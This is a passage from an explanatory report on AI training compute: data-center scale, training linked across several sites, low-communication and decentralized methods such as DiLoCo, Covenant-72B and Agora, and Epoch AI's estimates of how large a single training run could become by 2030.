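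These figures describe what a site could do at full speed. According to Epoch AI, actual power consumption averages 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Sites also do much work other than training a single model, such as running experiments or serving finished models to users.

The company that owns a supercomputer may not be the one using it. In May 2026, Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1. Quartz (2026) reported that the companies described it as having more than 220,000 GPUs and over 300 MW of power. Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2: SpaceX's own AI division, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a programming tool. The share each one uses is not public.

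Expanding a site can divide it further. SpaceX calls the first two groups of 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 separate clusters. At Colossus 1, the GB200s are much faster than the older chips, so in a synchronous run they would have to wait for the older chips to finish unless the developer gave the GB200s more of the work.

Someone who knew only the size of the whole Colossus 2 site could overestimate the compute of a training run on its first cluster by a factor of five. Suppose a developer trains for 90 days and each H100-equivalent does 4×10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier GPT-4 example. The first cluster could then deliver 8.6×10^26 FLOP, about 23 times the compute used to train Llama 3. The whole site, as of November 2026, could deliver 4.6×10^27 FLOP, about 120 times the Llama 3 figure.

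The gap has historically been even wider. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned supercomputers consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed.

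## Training across several sites and over the internet

The largest sites have so far had more computing power than any single training run needed, but a developer can spread a run that is too big for one site over several. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, distinguishes between a large company linking its own distant clusters and many people training a model together over the internet.

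A company training across several sites can lay its own optical fibre, and one pair of fibres carries about 50 trillion bits per second. Training over the internet can use home connections, which typically upload about 60 million bits per second, almost a million times less.

### Google's pods and Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Google has trained models across data centers since at least 2023. *Gemini* (2023), by the company's Gemini Team, describes training Gemini Ultra on TPU v4 pods in several data centers. Training was still synchronous, with data parallelism between pods and the model itself divided only within each pod.

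*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same arrangement with newer pods of 8,960 chips. Hardware failures interrupted the training run several times an hour, but each usually delayed it by only tens of seconds, because the other chips continued without the failed group at about 97% of normal speed. The chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. About 4.5% of the steps were repeats or steps that engineers later discarded, so roughly 89% of the time advanced the training.

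Google has not published how many pods it used to train Gemini 2.5 or how far apart they were. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* infers from the likely training compute that the run used 2 to 20 pods, probably in two to four buildings close together. If so, the run was more like Meta's test in adjacent buildings than a run across several states.

Microsoft plans to link sites that are much farther apart. Its *Infinite scale* (November 2025) announced a second Fairwater data center, near Atlanta, and a dedicated network linking it to the first, in Wisconsin. The two are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire. Microsoft says in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that it chose distant sites because land and power were available there. Alistair Speirs, a general manager at Microsoft, describes "a network of sites supporting that one job".

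This described what the design should do. Neither account names a model that Microsoft or its customers had trained at both sites, and Mark Russinovich, the technology chief of Microsoft's cloud business, said that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". The Wisconsin site could hardly have contributed at the time, because workers did not bring its equipment online until April 2026 and it was fully operational by June, according to Microsoft (2026).

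Two linked sites can also have less computing power than a single large one. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, updated in July 2026, estimates that the Atlanta site has 769,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI attributes another 446,000 to the first Wisconsin building. Together they have about 1.2 million, less than Colossus 2 alone had in November.

### The link that a trillion parameters need

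Suppose two campuses train a model with a trillion parameters, and each holds complete replicas of it. Each campus first sums the gradients from its own replicas into one array, which takes up 2 TB at two bytes per number. The campuses then combine their arrays with an all-reduce, which sends 2 TB across the link in each direction, regardless of how many chips each campus has.

If an update takes 5 seconds and the transfer can use all of that time, the link must carry 3.2 terabits per second, which equals the combined network bandwidth of just eight of Meta's 16,384 H100s. In practice the link has to be faster, because the gradients are complete only near the end of the backward pass.

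A stricter requirement is that the exchange take no more than 5% of the calculation time, or 0.25 seconds, even if none of it overlaps with calculation. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel one kilometre of fibre, so 1,000 km adds 5 milliseconds to each half of the exchange. Sending the data in the remaining 0.24 seconds requires about 67 terabits per second, which two pairs of fibres can carry.

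Epoch AI uses an installation cost of $53,000 per kilometre, so laying 1,000 km of cable would cost $53 million. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Fairwater Atlanta at $24.1 billion, about 450 times as much.

According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA tested such a connection by training a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Aigazine reports no meaningful loss of performance. The test supports the calculation for two sites, but a ring of many sites has more links that can fail.

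### Why data parallelism travels best

Tensor parallelism would work very badly over the same distance. Suppose Meta had trained Llama 3 with each tensor-parallel group of eight GPUs split evenly between two sites 1,000 km apart. Each GPU exchanges data with its group 1,024 times per training step and has to wait for almost all of these exchanges. At 5 milliseconds each, the delay alone would add 5.1 seconds to a 6.2-second step.

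The amount of data would be an even bigger problem. Tensor parallelism would have to send at least 280 TB in each direction per update, compared with 1.2 TB for the gradients and weights that data parallelism exchanges. Tensor-parallel traffic grows with the amount of text in the batch, while data-parallel traffic between sites depends only on model size. Expert parallelism has the same weakness as tensor parallelism, because tokens must be sent to their experts and back in nearly every layer.

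The choice between pipeline and data parallelism is less clear-cut. If one campus held the first half of Llama 3's layers and the other held the second half, only about 0.55 TB would cross in each direction per update, less than with data parallelism. That figure assumes each microbatch crosses once on the way forward and once on the way back. With Meta's interleaving, which kept the pipeline's idle time low, microbatches would cross repeatedly and the traffic would be 15 times as high. Both campuses would also have to stop if the link broke, whereas with data parallelism each has the whole model and can continue.

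### Ten gigawatts over 23 sites

Epoch AI projects that the largest training runs will need 4 to 16 GW of power by 2030. To test whether such a run could be split across smaller sites, it modelled a 10 GW run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fibre would connect the sites in a ring.

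The sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% utilization, these could do 5×10^28 FLOP in 100 days. That is 100 times the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run when Epoch AI published the analysis. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them per token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.

The time available for each update depends on the batch size. In published research, the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training text, and Epoch AI extrapolates from this to a batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. Training would then take about 1.8 million updates, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each.

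The gradient is 144 TB. The sites can complete an all-reduce by sending about 144 TB in each direction over each link of the ring, which takes 190 milliseconds at 6,000 terabits per second. The delay around the ring adds 24 milliseconds, so the all-reduce takes less than 5% of the time for a step.

A connection of this speed needs about 120 pairs of fibres between neighbouring sites. Epoch AI estimates that the cable would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million, together less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers. The GPU racks would cost another $150 billion.

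The model's weakest assumption is its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million tokens per update. If the run had to use that batch size, the calculation for each update would take only 0.27 seconds. An exchange of more than 0.2 seconds between sites would then nearly double the training time unless it overlapped with calculation. Links with more bandwidth would shorten the exchange, but the 24-millisecond delay would remain.

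Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large single campuses because a chain of sites needs permits in several states, adds links that can fail, and makes it harder to save checkpoints and coordinate the work. A single campus can also run any future training method, including those that require more communication. Epoch AI expects companies to build sites of up to a few gigawatts and link them mainly for runs above 10 GW.

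One reason for dividing the load across sites has weakened since Epoch AI wrote that it knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power. Mississippi later approved more than that for Colossus 2, though xAI still connected the site to the grid.

### DiLoCo: exchange less often

None of this works over ordinary internet connections. At 60 million bits per second, uploading the trillion-parameter model's 2 TB gradient once would take three days. Training DeepSeek-V3 by plain data parallelism at this speed would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

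Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed exchanging results much less often. (The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training.) Their method repeats five steps:

1. Every replica starts with the same weights and keeps a copy of them.
2. Each replica trains on its own text for up to 500 updates without contacting the others. An ordinary optimizer, the inner optimizer, makes these updates.
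3. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the saved copy. The result, called a pseudo-gradient, records how far each parameter has moved.
4. The replicas exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them.
5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, uses this average to update the saved weights, and all the replicas start again from the result.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. The simplest outer optimizer subtracts this average from 1.00 and gets 0.92, the average of the two new values. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses momentum, which carries over part of the updates from earlier rounds, so the parameter moves further when successive rounds push it in the same direction.

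In tests with eight replicas, Douillard and colleagues found that DiLoCo performed as well as synchronous training while communicating 500 times less. For the two campuses above, a 500-fold reduction would lower the minimum link speed from 3.2 terabits to 6.4 gigabits per second. An ordinary business internet connection can provide that, so DiLoCo could be useful to large companies too.

However, replicas diverge between exchanges, and the average of several separately trained models is usually slightly worse than one model trained on all the text. This gap widens as the number of replicas grows. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 replicas would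 need six times as much compute as a centralized run, but nobody has tested this extrapolation.

DiLoCo also leaves the link idle most of the time, then sends changes to the whole model at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a method that exchanges different parts of the model in turn while training continues. Epoch AI reports that this method, with four bits per number, needs about 100 times less bandwidth than plain data parallelism. This factor of 100 is a reduction in the required link speed, whereas DiLoCo's factor of 500 is a reduction in the number of exchanges.

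### Compression: exchange less each time

Developers can also shrink the pseudo-gradient by storing each number in fewer bits, as DeepSeek did for the traffic between its model's experts, or by sending only the largest changes.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combines both with a DiLoCo-like method called SparseLoCo. The software divides the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block by absolute value. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, since 12 bits are enough to number 4,096 places. This shrinks a block from 131,072 bits, at 32 bits per number, to 896, a factor of 146. The replicas exchange results only once every 30 updates, so total traffic falls by a factor of nearly 4,400.

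Each replica of the 72-billion-parameter model uploads about 2 GB per round instead of 288 GB per update. At 60 million bits per second, the 2 GB upload takes about four and a half minutes. Each replica also has to download what the others send.

After sending 64 numbers out of 4,096, the software keeps the rest, reduces them by 5%, and adds them to the next pseudo-gradient. Engineers call this error feedback. If a parameter moves slightly in the same direction every round, its total will eventually be large enough to be among the 64 sent.

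### INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model by the company Prime Intellect, was one of the first large models trained this way. The company trained it on a trillion tokens with up to 112 H100s in 14 places. Each replica made 100 updates between exchanges and sent its changes as 8-bit numbers.

Epoch AI reports that the 14 replicas calculated for about 38 minutes, then exchanged results for 7. The GPUs were therefore training for about 84% of the time, before counting other losses. In the all-reduce, each replica must receive about 19 GB, which over 7 minutes averages about 350 million bits per second. If the replicas had exchanged 32-bit gradients after every update, each 23 seconds of calculation would have required 28 minutes of communication.

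In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B, which was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, as the largest decentralized pre-training run to date. (Pre-training is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Each participant needed at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, so this was not a network of home computers. Late in training, each replica of the model had made 110,000 updates, using 393,000 tokens per update. Dividing 1.1 trillion by the product of these two figures suggests that fewer than 25 participants contributed to an average round.

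Anyone with the hardware could join, including people who wanted the reward without doing the work, so a program called a validator compares the model's loss on a small amount of text before and after applying a participant's update. Each participant has its own assigned text. If an update helps more on other text than on the assigned text, the validator gives it a negative score, because the participant may have copied someone else's work. The software also scales updates so that no participant can dominate the average by submitting a very large update.

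The table compares this run with three other models. The scores are percentages of correct answers in tests run by Lidin and colleagues. MMLU covers academic subjects, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text. Training compute is calculated using the 6-FLOP rule.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Internet | Internet | Centralized | Centralized |
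| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Training compute, FLOP | 6×10^22 | 4.8×10^23 | 5.5×10^23 | 8.4×10^23 |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B scored higher than the centralized models on MMLU and lower on HellaSwag. This shows that the internet run produced a competent model, but it is weak evidence about how much less efficient decentralized training is. The models were trained on different text, and better text can make up for a less efficient method. Covenant-72B also finished its training on selected material that included instructions, code and mathematics. A fair test would be to train the same model on the same text in one cluster and compare the losses.

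Another decentralized run, Nous Research's Consilience, went much less well. The model has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, but the version Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2 on MMLU, about what guessing would achieve on its four-option questions.

### A pipeline of consumer GPUs

DiLoCo needs a full copy of the model at each location, which rules out people with a single gaming GPU. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) instead divide the model's layers into seven pipeline stages, so each GPU holds only one. Their company, Pluralis Research, used this system to train the 8.6-billion-parameter Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Most of the 330 contributing machines had consumer GPUs.

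Small programs called trainers send each microbatch through one GPU per stage, giving faster GPUs more work and avoiding any that have failed. GPUs that run the same stage occasionally average a small part of their weights in the background. The system is designed for connections of hundreds of megabits per second, with delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

The layer results that pass between stages would normally be too large for such connections, so Agora compresses them to about a hundredth of their size. Epoch AI explains that larger models should also have an advantage here, because communication takes up a smaller share of their training time. If every layer becomes twice as wide, the results for each token double in size, but the arithmetic quadruples.

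The run's 330 machines together had about the same peak speed as 41 H100s. They processed about 170,000 tokens a second, or 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations their GPUs could have done at peak speed. Avraham and colleagues put this at 63% of the efficiency of a centralized H100 cluster. The run used about 22% of its GPUs' peak speed, compared with 34% for the cluster.

Unlike Lidin and colleagues, they compared the training loss with that of a centralized reference run. The two losses stayed close throughout, even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. In smaller experiments with billion-parameter models, training still worked when some machines had ten times the computing power of others. The results got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging.

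### Reinforcement learning needs less exchange

After pre-training, developers often improve a model by reinforcement learning. The model generates many answers to each problem, a program scores them, and the optimizer makes the better answers more likely. Generating the answers takes most of the GPU time, and this work suits scattered computers because they can generate different answers without communicating with each other.

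A computer that writes answers has to download new versions of the model, but it sends back only text. For a model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each, a new version is 64 GB, while an answer with 10,000 tokens is perhaps 40 KB. The computer can also keep writing during the download, using a version that is a few updates old.

Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI called the largest decentralized run of its kind in December 2025. More than 800 machines helped further train an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines that generated answers used four times as much computing power as those that updated the model. But Prime Intellect did the reinforcement learning for the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized cluster.

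This division of labour doesn't remove the need for a good starting model. INTELLECT-2 started from a model that another developer had already trained.

### How far behind the frontier

Grok 4's training used about 5×10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is roughly 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B's training used and about 19,000 times as much as Pluralis-8B's.

Epoch AI found that the largest data centers of late 2025 were about 300 times as fast as the largest active decentralized network, which trained Covenant-72B. It estimated the network's useful speed at 9×10^17 FLOP/s. This seems high, since 25 participants with eight B200s each would have a peak of only 4.4×10^17 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, though some participants contributed more GPUs. The largest data centers have since grown. On Epoch AI's assumptions of 30% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, Colossus 2 could do about 9×10^20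 useful operations a second in November 2026, nearly 1,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for the network.

Epoch AI calculates that the compute used in decentralized training runs has grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold a year for frontier models. At these rates, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But this growth may not last, because it started from tiny experiments. Covenant-72B used no more compute than the largest decentralized runs in Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, which used up to 6×10^23 FLOP. For the trend to continue, a run of about 10^25 FLOP would have to appear by early 2027.

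Bandwidth probably won't stop this growth. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression would have allowed INTELLECT-1's developers to train a model eight times as large on the same connections, using about 64 times the compute. Overlapping communication with calculation could increase the compute another fourfold. Together, these would bring the run to about 1.5×10^25 FLOP, close to the compute used to train GPT-4, though nobody has shown that all the methods work together at that scale.

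The harder problem is getting enough chips. Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents in the world in December 2025, with less than 2% of them at the largest site, so the chips exist. But their owners would have to contribute them to a shared project instead of using or renting them out. Epoch AI looks at two earlier networks to judge how many might:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins on their computers, reached 2.4×10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. In 100 days, that speed would deliver 2×10^25 FLOP, about as much as GPT-4's training took. The estimate assumes that all of this speed would go into training. At the 22% utilization calculated for Agora, the total would be under 5×10^24.
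- Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion worth of equipment. The same money would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3×10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin attracted this investment by paying its participants, and a training network would have to find a comparable source of income.

From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and, with longer runs, train models with 50 to 5,000 times today's compute. It expects this to allow three to six more years of growth at the current rate. But at 20-fold a year, decentralized runs would reach that limit in 1.3 to 2.8 years. If frontier training compute kept growing 5-fold a year, decentralized runs would still be about 20 to 160 times smaller than frontier runs by then.

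That supports Epoch AI's view that they will not catch up this decade. Large companies could close the gap by joining, but they have little reason to, since they can afford more efficient data centers. Many proposals for overseeing AI depend on the gap staying large.

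## How large could one training run become? Epoch AI's model of the limits

Nobody owns enough chips to test how large a single training run can become, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated the limit. They assumed that a run must finish in three months and looked for the size at which adding chips stops being worthwhile. With H100s, utilization starts to fall at about 10^28 FLOP, and runs above about 10^31 FLOP cannot finish in time with any number of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of the same work, gives 2×10^28 and 2×10^31 FLOP.

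The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. The first limit is 40 times as large and the second is 40,000 times as large. Both limits depend on assumptions that could shift them by several powers of ten.

### Why more chips mean smaller pieces

With 20 training tokens per parameter, the 6-FLOP rule becomes:

training compute = 6 × parameters × 20 × parameters = 120 × parameters²

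A run with 100 times the compute therefore has ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. To finish in the same three months, it needs 100 times as many chips. If the batch stays the same size, each update involves only ten times as much arithmetic, so each chip does a tenth as much per update. There are also ten times as many updates, so each has to finish in a tenth of the time.

Small pieces of work are inefficient because shrinking a piece reduces its arithmetic more than its network traffic. Suppose a server holds a square block of a weight matrix. Halving the block's sides cuts the arithmetic per token to a quarter but only halves the data the server has to exchange with other servers. Below a certain block size, the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic.

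For a server with eight H100s, the block needs at least about 26,400 rows and columns. The server can do 19,800 multiplications in the time it takes to receive one number over the network. In a full forward and backward pass, it does six multiplications per token for each weight in the block and receives eight numbers per token for each row. Multiplying and receiving take equally long when the block has 19,800 × 8/6 = 26,400 rows and columns.

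The number of tokens in a microbatch also has a minimum. For every microbatch, the server reads the running gradient total for each weight from memory and writes it back, which takes the same time however many tokens there are. With fewer than about 590 tokens, memory access takes longer than the arithmetic.

At full speed, the server multiplies the smallest efficient block by 590 tokens in 104 microseconds. The rest of the calculation is about how many of these multiplications must happen one after another.

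Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a model with 100 layers, each with two large matrices, and one pipeline stage per layer. Keeping every stage busy requires about 200 microbatches per batch, using a schedule that fills idle time with the part of the backward pass that no other stage is waiting for. Each server does six multiplications per microbatch, or 1,200 per update. These take 0.125 seconds in total, compared with 6.2 seconds per update for Llama 3.

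A 90-day run has time for 62 million such updates. At 4 million tokens each, they cover 250 trillion tokens, enough to train a model with 12.5 trillion parameters. That training takes 1.9×10^28 FLOP, which requires 2.4 million H100s running at full speed for the 90 days.

Their full simulation, which searches for the fastest way to divide the work, gives nearly the same result. The "utilization cliff" is the point where utilization falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For models without experts, that happens at 2×10^28 FLOP on H100s and 3×10^28 on the older A100s. The H100's limit is lower because its arithmetic speed improved more than its memory and network. For mixture-of-experts models, the H100 figure rises to 7×10^28.

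Beyond the cliff, each additional chip still adds output, but less than before. As long as bandwidth is the limit, ten times as many chips produce roughly five times the output.

### The latency limit

Developers can get more bandwidth by buying more chips and cables, but that doesn't shorten the delay before each result arrives. In tests on an A100, even tiny matrix multiplications took about 4.5 microseconds. Combining the results over a network adds a delay of similar size, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 9 microseconds in total.

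A microbatch has to pass through two multiplications per layer on the way forward and two on the way back. One update therefore takes at least 4 × layers × latency, and the number of updates is tokens ÷ batch size:

training time ≥ 4 × layers × latency × tokens / batch size

With 100 layers and 9 microseconds, an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. The table shows the rest of the calculation and compares the result with the two limits on efficient training, all for a 90-day run with batches of 4 million tokens.

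| | Efficient, limited by bandwidth | Efficient, limited by latency | Fastest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per multiplication | 104 µs | 9 µs | 9 µs |
| Multiplications in sequence per update | 1,200 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Shortest update | 125 ms | 10.8 ms | 3.6 ms |
| Updates in 90 days | 62 million | 720 million | 2.2 billion |
| Training tokens | 2.5×10^14 | 2.9×10^15 | 8.6×10^15 |
| Parameters | 12.5 trillion | 144 trillion | 432 trillion |
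| Training compute, FLOP | 1.9×10^28 | 2.5×10^30 | 2.2×10^31 |

Latency limits the number of tokens, and the number of tokens determines the size of the model. That is why the largest possible run grows with the square of the batch size:

largest run = 0.3 × (batch size × training time / (4 × layers × latency))²

Doubling the batch allows four times the compute, as does halving the latency or the number of layers. A tenfold reduction in latency would allow 100 times the compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that hardware can reduce latency by much more than that, because a tenfold reduction would already bring it to only a few times the latency of a single access to a chip's own memory.

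The factor of 0.3 is based on 20 tokens per parameter, and developers now often use more. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens for each parameter in use. At that ratio, a model trained on the same number of tokens would be a twentieth the size, and the limit would drop to about 10^30 FLOP. But DeepSeek also used batches of up to 63 million tokens, which by the same formula would raise the limit about 250-fold.

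Training runs would become unaffordable long before they reached the latency limit. At the 2024 rental price of $3.50 an hour per H100, and with 40% utilization, a run of 2×10^28 FLOP would cost about $49 billion, and a run of 2×10^31 FLOP would cost about $49 trillion.

### Better hardware has already moved the cliff

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated improved versions of the H100 cluster. For models without experts, cutting all delays to a tenth raised the cliff from 2×10^28 to 10^29 FLOP. Connecting every GPU at NVLink speed raised it to 4×10^29. Both changes together raised it to 5×10^31.

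NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks are a large step towards the second of these changes. With the specifications given earlier for 72 Blackwell GPUs and an 800 gigabit-per-second network connection for each, the smallest piece of work a rack can do efficiently is a block of about 30,000 × 30,000 weights and 560 tokens. An H100 server needs a block of about the same size, but the rack calculates 20 times as fast and finishes in about 6 microseconds instead of 104. That is shorter than the assumed latency of 9 microseconds, so latency would become the first limit, at 2.5×10^30 FLOP.

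This estimate is probably too high, since the simulation gave only 4×10^29 even with NVLink between all GPUs. For current hardware, a cliff between 10^29 and 10^30 FLOP seems more realistic than the published 2×10^28.

### How fast can the batch grow?

Hardware matters less to the result than the critical batch size. It grows as models improve, but estimates of how quickly differ a lot.

For their cautious estimate, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conjecture that the critical batch size is inversely proportional to the reducible loss, the part of the loss that a perfect model would not have. A 2022 study of how loss depends on model size and data found that the reducible loss is roughly inversely proportional to the sixth root of compute. The critical batch size would then grow roughly as the sixth root of compute.

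In 2024, DeepSeek's researchers instead reported an exponent of about 0.33, and Zhang and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows with the number of training tokens to the power of 0.47. Tokens grow with the square root of compute, so this corresponds to an exponent of about 0.24 for compute.

| Exponent | Batch growth for 1,000 times the compute | Utilization cliff, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
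| 1/6 | 3× | 2×10^28 |
| 0.24 | 5× | 3×10^30 |
| 0.33 | 10× | 3×10^33 |

The cliff moves so far because the limits depend on the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers. Larger models usually have more layers. With an exponent of 1/6, batch size and the number of layers grow at almost the same rate, so the ratio hardly changes. If batch size grows faster, a larger run can use a larger batch, which makes a still larger run possible.

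With DeepSeek's exponent, the latency limit rises to 3×10^36 FLOP. A run of that size would use more energy than the world does in a year, so latency would no longer matter in practice.

The more recent *Power Lines* (2025) supports faster growth than the cautious estimate. It finds that the critical batch size grows as a power of the number of training tokens, and that Zhang and colleagues' result fits its measurements. It gives their law as 22.91 × tokens^0.47, while Epoch AI gives the coefficient as 17.75. This discrepancy would change the limits by only about a factor of two. A bigger uncertainty is that Zhang and colleagues fitted the law to a model with 302 million parameters, and a run at the cliff would train one about 40,000 times as large.

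The exponents may also measure different things. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical batch size, which concerns the trade-off between training time and efficiency, from the optimal batch size, which gives the best final model. DeepSeek's exponent seems to describe the optimal size. If so, it doesn't directly show how far a developer could enlarge the batch to finish training sooner.

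*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) offers a way to answer that question with a formula that predicts a model's loss from the number of parameters, the number of updates and the batch size. Earlier scaling laws combined the last two into a single number of tokens. The formula also covers batches larger or smaller than ideal. Near the latency limit, a developer might deliberately exceed the critical batch size and accept some wasted computation, and a formula of this kind could estimate how much.

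Real training runs suggest that the exponent of 1/6 is too low, or at least that the formula's starting point is. The baseline formula in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation gives a batch of about 9 million tokens for Llama 3, but Meta used 16 million. Even with its allowance for mixture-of-experts models, the formula gives about 27 million for DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek used 63 million. Neither company has shown that its batch was below the critical size, but both trained competitive models with batches this large.

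Two other changes would ease the latency limit. Models could have fewer, wider layers, though there is little research on how much that harms them. Developers could also train on fewer tokens per parameter, but that would produce a worse model for the same compute.

### What the model leaves out

Most of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplifications make large runs look easier than they are. They assume that tokens spread evenly over the experts and that each token needs only one. They leave out part of the data movement in attention. They assume that most communication overlaps with calculation. They also assume that adding participants does not slow an all-reduce, although it does with NVIDIA's standard software.

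The largest omission is hardware failure. A run at the cliff would use about 300,000 H100 servers. At the failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a server would fail every two minutes. Meta's recovery method stops the whole machine for about three minutes per failure, so the run would hardly advance. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call failures at this scale "nontrivial but likely manageable". That looks optimistic for H100s but more plausible for newer chips, since about 140,000 Rubins, calculating with 8-bit numbers, could do as much arithmetic as the 2.4 million H100s.

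Other assumptions make large runs look harder. The three-month limit is a choice, and the latency limit quadruples if the run lasts six months. The calculation also assumes that every chip must finish an update before any can start the next. Methods such as DiLoCo relax this requirement but somewhat reduce the trained model's quality.

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In a broader forecast from 2024, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's training. It estimated four limits separately:

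| Limit | Available in 2030 | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips for one run | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Training data | 4×10^14 to 2×10^16 tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency is the most distant of the four limits. The estimate is similar to the earlier one but uses different assumptions. Epoch AI assumed a much longer delay per layer, 290 to 440 microseconds instead of 36, because messages in a large network pass through several layers of switches. It offset this by assuming batches of at least 60 million tokens and runs of up to nine months.

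Power looked likely to be the first constraint to limit the size of a training run. Llama 3's cluster needed 27 MW, including cooling, and a run of 2×10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3's. At the same efficiency and run length, it would need 135 GW. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW.

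Epoch AI estimated how many chips one run could use by assuming that the leading company would own a third of the world's AI computing capacity and use 80% of that share for training. The 80% comes from a rule of thumb that assumes serving a model takes about as much compute as training it did, and that each new model takes four times as much compute to train as the last. The company would then use four fifths of its capacity to train the new model and one fifth to serve the old one. One run could therefore use about 26% of all AI chips.

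### The forecast's inputs in 2026

Power has grown faster than the forecast required. According to Epoch AI, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had about 1,037 MW for its computing equipment in early November 2026, so one campus has already reached the bottom of the range for 2030. The central estimate for all AI data centers in the United States was 30 GW by 2030. The 99 sites that Epoch AI now tracks, some of them in other countries, have 20.4 GW, including cooling.

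Chip production has also grown within the forecast range. The forecast assumed that manufacturers would make 30–100% more chips each year and that chips would get 44% faster each year, so the computing capacity they sell would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, with some signs of a slowdown but no statistically significant one. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, compared with the 1.5 to 3.5 million that existed worldwide at the start of 2024.

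The data estimate remains the hardest to check. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2×10^29 FLOP needs about 800 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains around 500 trillion tokens of text, so developers would have to add images and video, repeat some of the text or generate more with models. The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Meituan reported more than 35 trillion for LongCat-2.0 in 2026.

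The weakest input is the 26% share. Manufacturers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. A quarter of these would be about 5 million, or 11 times the capacity of the largest site at that time. At 40% utilization, they could deliver 1.6×10^28 FLOP in 90 days, about 30 times the compute used to train Grok 4. The 2030 forecast describes what one company could do if it put most of its chips into a single run, which no company is known to have done.

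Growth in the largest known run also seems to have paused. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest in September 2026. Companies may have trained larger models without publishing enough information for an estimate. If Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP really were still the record at the end of 2026, reaching 2×10^29 by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 4.5-fold a year, close to the historical rate.

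### From a site's chips to a training run

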